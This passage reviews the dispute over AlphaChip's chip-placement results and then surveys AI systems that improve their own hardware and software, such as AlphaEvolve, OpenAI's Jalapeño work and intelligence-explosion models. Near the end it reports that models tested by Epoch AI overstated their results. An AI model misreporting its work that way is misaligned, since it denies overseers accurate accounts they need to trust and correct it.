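Google declined to publish the study. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, write that an independent committee at the company found that the study's experiments didn't support its conclusions. They say they gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. They also say that Markov's critique presented the study as a separate evaluation without disclosing that he had co-authored it. Because Markov worked on both, his article and the internal study are not independent of each other. Outsiders can't settle who was right about the TPU blocks, so tests on public circuits are more important.

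Researchers at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) ran such tests in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). They used Google's released code, rebuilt two parts that Google had supplied only as compiled programs, and made their own circuits public. Annealing, human designers and a commercial tool from the design-software company Cadence all did better overall than AlphaChip.

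Goldie and colleagues object that the Cadence tool is closed-source software released years after their method and might build on it. They also report a blind study from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour because the engineers judged final chip metrics without knowing which method had made each layout. But licence terms prevented Google from publishing the comparison, and the blocks are secret.

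The UCSD team answered the point about dates in their next study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025). Cadence's tool had been available since 2019, and the team ran its 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions on one circuit. Even the worst of the three produced wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's.

### Did the 2023 study run the real method?

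Goldie and colleagues argue that the 2023 study tested a severely weakened version of AlphaChip. It had no pre-training, which they compare to judging the Go program AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go. It used 26 processes to collect experience and 8 GPUs, compared with the *Nature* team's 512 and 16. Training stopped before the policy had converged. The test circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's work was at 7 nanometres and below, where wires get congested sooner.

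The UCSD team had reasons for leaving out pre-training. Google stated in its instructions that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the original paper, and it didn't release a pre-trained policy until August 2024. Markov adds that Google researchers reported in a 2022 paper that pre-training on varied TPU blocks saved time without improving the final layouts. Goldie and colleagues reply that the released code always allowed pre-training, since pre-training only means running the method on several circuits. Their objection to the omission is fair, because every AlphaChip result in the original paper's main table came from a pre-trained policy.

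Critics also faulted the *Nature* paper for leaving out a step. Before placing anything, Google's code used a rough layout from commercial software to adjust the clusters of standard cells. The 2023 study found that this shortened wires by 7–10%. Goldie and colleagues reran a TPU block without the rough layout and saw no loss. The later UCSD study also found little difference, so the omission was a reporting failure that probably didn't inflate the results.

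### The 2025 reassessment

Cheng and colleagues redid the work with these objections in mind. They fine-tuned Google's own pre-trained policy, used 256 collecting processes, doubled the training length, and repeated runs that failed. They added circuits in a 7-nanometre process. They kept 8 GPUs, citing the 2022 Google paper's recommendation, and said that extra collecting processes only made training faster. The journal accepted the study in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

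They also strengthened annealing by running eighty copies in parallel. After each tenth of the run, they duplicated the best eight to replace the others. The table gives the wire length in metres after full routing for three public processor designs.

| Circuit | Process | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence tool | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 45 nm | 5.00 | 3.98 | 5.13 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
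| BlackParrot | 45 nm | 33.17 | 28.94 | 26.85 | 23.14 | 25.92 |
| MemPool | 45 nm | 112.49 | 115.23 | 113.32 | 102.91 | 107.60 |
| Ariane | 7 nm | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot | 7 nm | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool | 7 nm | 27.21 | 26.90 | 26.24 | 23.26 | 24.57 |

With three more tests at 12 nanometres included, the Cadence tool produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all nine cases, by 8.5% to 34%. Annealing and the human designers each produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven. AlphaChip did better on timing, with smaller total timing violations than annealing in more than half the cases. It also needed far more computing. If one GPU counts as ten CPUs, as in the *Nature* paper, BlackParrot at 45 nanometres took about 21,500 CPU-hours with AlphaChip, 896 with annealing and fewer than 3 with the Cadence tool.

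Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. On that BlackParrot circuit, AlphaChip needed 47.8 metres of wire when trained from scratch and 33.2 with Google's pre-trained policy. Pre-training also helped on the 7-nanometre MemPool, where training from scratch failed altogether. But even with pre-training, AlphaChip used more wire than all four alternatives on both circuits.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap with annealing. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, nine AlphaChip runs from scratch had an average wirelength of 1.008 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.015, while ten annealing runs averaged 0.898, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Poor training is also an unlikely explanation. On the one 7-nanometre circuit that Google has released, the UCSD team's AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, lower than the 0.787 of Google's reference run, and annealing reached 0.750.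 The team then enlarged this circuit to 532 macros, because Google had said it used AlphaChip on blocks with over 500. AlphaChip took 189 hours on the enlarged circuit, while annealing took 10 hours and produced an estimated wirelength 12% shorter.

The study assesses the method as published in 2021. Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for placing the standard-cell clusters, and Jiang, Songhori and colleagues had already built it into the system in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Cheng and colleagues left DREAMPlace out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the original claims, so Google's current internal version may do better than the one in the table.

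### Does a low proxy cost mean a good chip?

In their 2020 paper, Goldie and Mirhoseini warned that if a proxy correlates poorly with the true objective, "we are solving the wrong problem". The UCSD team tested AlphaChip's proxy cost with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the layouts identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. In the 2023 study, proxy cost had a correlation of 0.26 with routed wirelength and 0.05 with power.

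Goldie and colleagues answer that these correlations are weak but positive, and that language models also learn from a noisy signal when they predict the next word. They also criticise the use of a single 45-nanometre circuit and the exclusion of layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the test at 7 nanometres, the correlation rose to 0.40 for wirelength and 0.32 for power, but it was below 0.1 for both timing measures. They again excluded layouts with higher proxy costs, which tends to lower any correlation. The proxy may well separate good layouts from terrible ones, but it is a poor guide for choosing among good layouts, which a method has to do to beat an expert.

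On MemPool at 45 nanometres, AlphaChip had the lowest proxy cost of any method, 1.11 against 1.58 for the Cadence tool, but after routing, the Cadence layout had 8.5% less wire than AlphaChip's and almost no timing misses. A better learning algorithm would not have fixed this, because AlphaChip already had the lowest proxy cost, which is what it was trained to minimise. The 2017 system did not have this problem, since its reward came from the running time itself.

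Markov argues that AlphaChip can't be credited with the timing gains reported in *Nature* for five blocks, because it never optimises timing. He adds that timing varies a lot between runs. The gains may be real, but five blocks without repeated runs are weak evidence that AlphaChip caused them.

### Does use in real chips show that it is better?

Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next-generation Trillium and 7 in Axion, Google's data-centre CPU. They say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts and would never accept worse ones for the sake of a research paper. A senior vice-president of MediaTek, a chip company, announced in 2024 that the firm had extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips.

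Markov suggests that Google may have used its own method for its own sake, on blocks that don't limit the speed of the chip. He has no direct evidence of this, and the growing number of layouts makes it less plausible. He is harder to answer when he argues that Google has published no measurements from production chips and that annealing might have served just as well in the same design process. Production use shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture and that engineers kept choosing them, but not how they compare with the best alternative.

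Both sides' results could be correct. Google pre-trains on TPU blocks and then places other TPU blocks, possibly including revised versions of the same design. Markov cites the 2022 Google paper as evidence that pre-training on earlier versions of a netlist improves quality somewhat. A policy could do well in that setting and badly on an unfamiliar processor. Results from Google on public circuits with many macros would help test this.

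Goldie and colleagues say they have published results on public circuits, for Ariane in *Nature* and for circuits from a 2015 contest in the paper by Jiang and colleagues. Markov replies that the contest circuits have only a few macros each. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, asked Google for benchmark results in 2024, but the company did not supply any.

Other groups have since developed learned macro placers, and *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists several. These placers do little to settle the dispute over AlphaChip because, according to Cheng and colleagues, most of the papers presenting them tested on old contest circuits and didn't report final chip metrics.

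### The lawsuit and the journals' investigations

Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued for wrongful termination under California's whistleblower law, alleging fraud and scientific misconduct in the AlphaChip research. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. In July 2023 the court refused to dismiss the case, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

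On 20 September 2023 *Nature* added an editor's note to the paper, warning that its performance claims "have been called into question" and that the editors were investigating. The next day the journal published the retraction of a 2021 commentary introducing the paper. The commentary's author, Andrew Kahng, was a senior member of the UCSD team and a co-author of RePlAce. According to the retraction notice, new information about the paper's methods had changed his assessment.

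*Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as telling them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In late September the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors, with more detail on the method and a result for one more TPU block. It did not retract the paper. Markov thinks the addendum left all the major concerns unanswered.

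Markov first posted his critique as a preprint, *The False Dawn* (2023), and *Communications of the ACM* published the revised version in late 2024. Goldie and colleagues complain that he did not disclose his senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing design software, or his part in the internal Google study. In 2026 the article carried an expression of concern from its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which said it was investigating "the content and transparency of disclosure".

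## AI systems that improve the hardware and software they run on

The 2017 placement system was a neural network that shortened the training of other neural networks, which makes it an early case of AI improving its own infrastructure. People at Google soon described such work this way. Jeff Dean, one of the paper's authors, gave a keynote in August 2017 at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, and McLellan (2017) reported on it under the title *Machine Learning for Higher Performance Machine Learning*. In a later talk, *AI for AI Systems and Chips*, Mirhoseini presented device placement and chip placement side by side. According to the slides, the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with every 18 months under Moore's law.

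Woodside (2023) collected such cases in *Examples of AI Improving AI* for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In one, AI systems design GPU circuits that people used to design. The list also mentions warnings about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI systems. Faster infrastructure could lead to this only if each gain helps produce the next.

### One-off and compounding gains

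A placement that cuts running time by a fraction s multiplies throughput by 1/(1 − s). A 20% cut therefore gives 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the throughput, and that gain stays constant for as long as the network runs. The gain compounds only if the extra throughput produces a better optimiser, which then cuts running time further.

If every round cut running time by another 20%, ten rounds would multiply throughput by 1.25^10, or about 9.3. But if each round saved half as much as the one before (20%, 10%, 5% and so on), throughput would never pass 1.54 times its starting level, even in a closed loop where the system keeps improving what it runs on.

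The networks that the 2017 policy sped up were not used to design placements, and the policy's own training started afresh on each graph. The only direct feedback was within a single search, where timing runs got shorter as the sampled placements got faster. Any longer-term feedback depended on people. The policy's design was based on translation networks, so researchers who could train those networks faster might eventually have built a better policy.

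AlphaChip came closer, because it helped design the layouts of the TPUs on which Google trains neural networks. In 2020 Goldie and Mirhoseini wrote of "a symbiotic relationship between hardware and AI", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google Invents AI That Learns a Key Part of Chip Design*. Mirhoseini told the magazine that some new networks ran poorly on existing accelerators because engineers had designed the chips about two years earlier, before those networks existed. A shorter design cycle would narrow that gap. It is unclear how much AlphaChip contributed, given the dispute over whether it beats older methods.

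### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves programs using Gemini, Google's family of large language models. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person writes the instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Gemini proposes changes to the code, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system stores the best correct versions in a database, from which it draws its next starting points.

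One of its first uses was another placement problem. Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can't give a job to a machine that has run out of memory, even if half of its CPU capacity is idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c and m are the fractions of the machine's free CPU and free memory that the job would take. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so a machine scores higher if the job would use up both resources evenly. A machine scores −2.4 if the job would take 20% of each, and −4.75 if it would take 10% of the CPU and 40% of the memory.

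The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google chose it over a deep reinforcement learning method because it performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behavior, none of which they could do with the 2017 policy.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator) used for matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. Like the 2017 system, it scored each candidate by its running time on real hardware. The new kernel was 23% faster, which saves about 19% of its running time, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve made a second kernel, for the attention step of a model running on GPUs, up to 32.5% faster, and human experts checked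 that the final code was correct for every possible input.

Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's programs, and one of those programs, a faster kernel, is used to train Gemini, which completes the loop. One cycle raised training throughput by only about 1%, though, and AlphaEvolve's developers said in 2025 that each cycle took months.

The system's first contribution to a TPU was even smaller. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Software used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the finished chip may have gained nothing. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, but the company gave no figures for the area, power or time saved on those chips. The system had also found better rules for managing a cache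 (a small, fast memory) in two days, which had previously taken people months. Google measured all the AlphaEvolve gains above on its own systems.

### OpenAI's chip-design work

OpenAI developed Jalapeño, its first chip, with the chip company Broadcom for inference, which means running trained models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping the team get from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory, in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put the time at about 16 months, counting from the first hiring. Nobody built the same chip without AI, so neither figure shows how much time AI saved.

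*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes the models' work on individual circuits, and *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the figures. In early 2025, OpenAI's team began using AI to redesign the chip's arithmetic circuits, starting with GPT-4o, by then an older model. One multiplier became about 15% smaller and took one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes cut the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. The whole chip shrank by less, since it also contains memory and communication circuits.

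The same approach improved parts of AMD's top GPU, with a best result of 14% on combined measures of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this took under five months and would normally take about a year. AMD included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture. These gains are more convincing than those from the first TPU rewrite because AMD's engineers had already optimised the circuits heavily. As a test of designing a chip from start to finish, OpenAI also had its models improve RISC-V cores, which are processors built around an open instruction set, and design one from a written specification.

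People still did much of the work on the Jalapeño chip. OpenAI's engineers directed the models, Broadcom handled the implementation, and the final checks before manufacture used standard design software, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *RSI 的新闭环* (2026).

Once the Jalapeño chip existed, OpenAI's models wrote kernels for it. On selected blocks of one language model, these kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. OpenAI calls this "a powerful new development loop", but notes that the figures don't apply to the full model. Jalapeño is an inference chip, and the company will keep using Nvidia's accelerators for training. It could still speed up the next round of chip design, because AI agents use inference to rewrite circuits, and reinforcement learning uses it to generate answers for scoring.

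All these figures except the 16 months come from OpenAI's account of its own work. Shan and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, visited the company's labs and ran their own benchmark on Jalapeño. They found that on several open models it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. The benchmark doesn't show how much of that performance came from AI and how much from the engineers.

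### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which describes its purpose on its website as "Recursive Self-Improvement via AI for Chip Design & Chip Design for AI". In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Mirhoseini had argued in 2020 that AI methods change faster than anyone can build chips for them, so faster chip design would let the two develop together. Sequoia Capital, one of Ricursive's investors, makes the same argument.

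*Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* announced the release of a language model by Ricursive Intelligence and reported that an internal variant runs the company's chip-design platform. Ripple cost $32 million to develop. It scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents, which the company says is a record for an American model with downloadable weights. Its training recipe needed up to 16 times less compute than the team's initial recipe to reach the same level of performance on code.

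That is a far larger gain than any of the infrastructure savings above, but the company's researchers got it by testing changes to the architecture and data on small models and keeping what worked, not through a loop between AI and chips. They designed Ripple to run on Nvidia hardware. The announcement describes the model as a way "to begin closing the loop" but includes no results from the chip-design platform.

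### Whether the gains add up to fast self-improvement

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that AI progress "compounds fastest when the entire system improves together". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought make a more careful version of the case in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or the number of chips produced. Better software can run immediately on existing chips, while a new chip design has to be manufactured and more production may need new factories. They argue that any of the three loops could accelerate progress, but that the hardware loops would start more slowly.

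The main objection is that returns diminish, because an optimiser makes the easy improvements first and a fixed system can only be improved so far. Borg can't use more than 100% of a data centre, and no placement can run a network faster than the hardware allows. Supporters can answer that the systems being optimised keep changing. Every new chip and every new type of model needs new kernels, which is why OpenAI's models had so much to improve on Jalapeño. Nikolić, a chip researcher interviewed by Tom's Hardware, expects engineers to use the time AI saves them to try designs they would not otherwise have attempted.

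In another Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson examine how strong diminishing returns would have to be to stop the software loop. Suppose software efficiency is S = R^k, where R is the total research done so far, and AI does all the research at a speed proportional to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^((1−k)/k) times as long as the one before. With k = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With k = 1, they all take the same time, and with k = 2, each takes 29% less time. Eth and Davidson think k could well be above 1. However, the model only applies once AI can do the research without people, and in all the cases above people chose the problem and decided what counted as a better answer.

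Manufacturing time sets a limit that better algorithms can't remove. Chip design usually takes 18 to 24 months, and 虎嗅网 reports that AI is bringing this below a year. If each generation of chips gave 1.25 times the throughput, a two-year cycle would yield about 12% a year and a one-year cycle 25%. But design is only part of the cycle. By Shan and colleagues' dates, Jalapeño taped out in late 2025, and OpenAI plans to start deploying it by the end of 2026, about a year after the design was finished. Companies can overlap generations, as OpenAI is doing with its second and third chips, but engineers must then settle much of the next design before seeing the last one in use.

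Feedback is also slow during design. 虎嗅网 notes that a circuit change that looks better at an early stage is not necessarily better after layout and routing, and that even intermediate results can take days. Similarly, a better proxy cost in AlphaChip did not guarantee a better final design. Chip companies also keep most real designs private, which limits what a model can learn from. In September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys agreed to train a model to operate Synopsys's design tools and interpret their output. That should remove some of the human work between attempts, but the tools will still take as long to run.

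The need for human input may limit progress most at the stage of deciding what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. This was a single task, and models of the same generation beat experts at writing kernels. Kernel writing has a clear score and an existing version to improve, whereas inventing a training method has to start from an idea. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.
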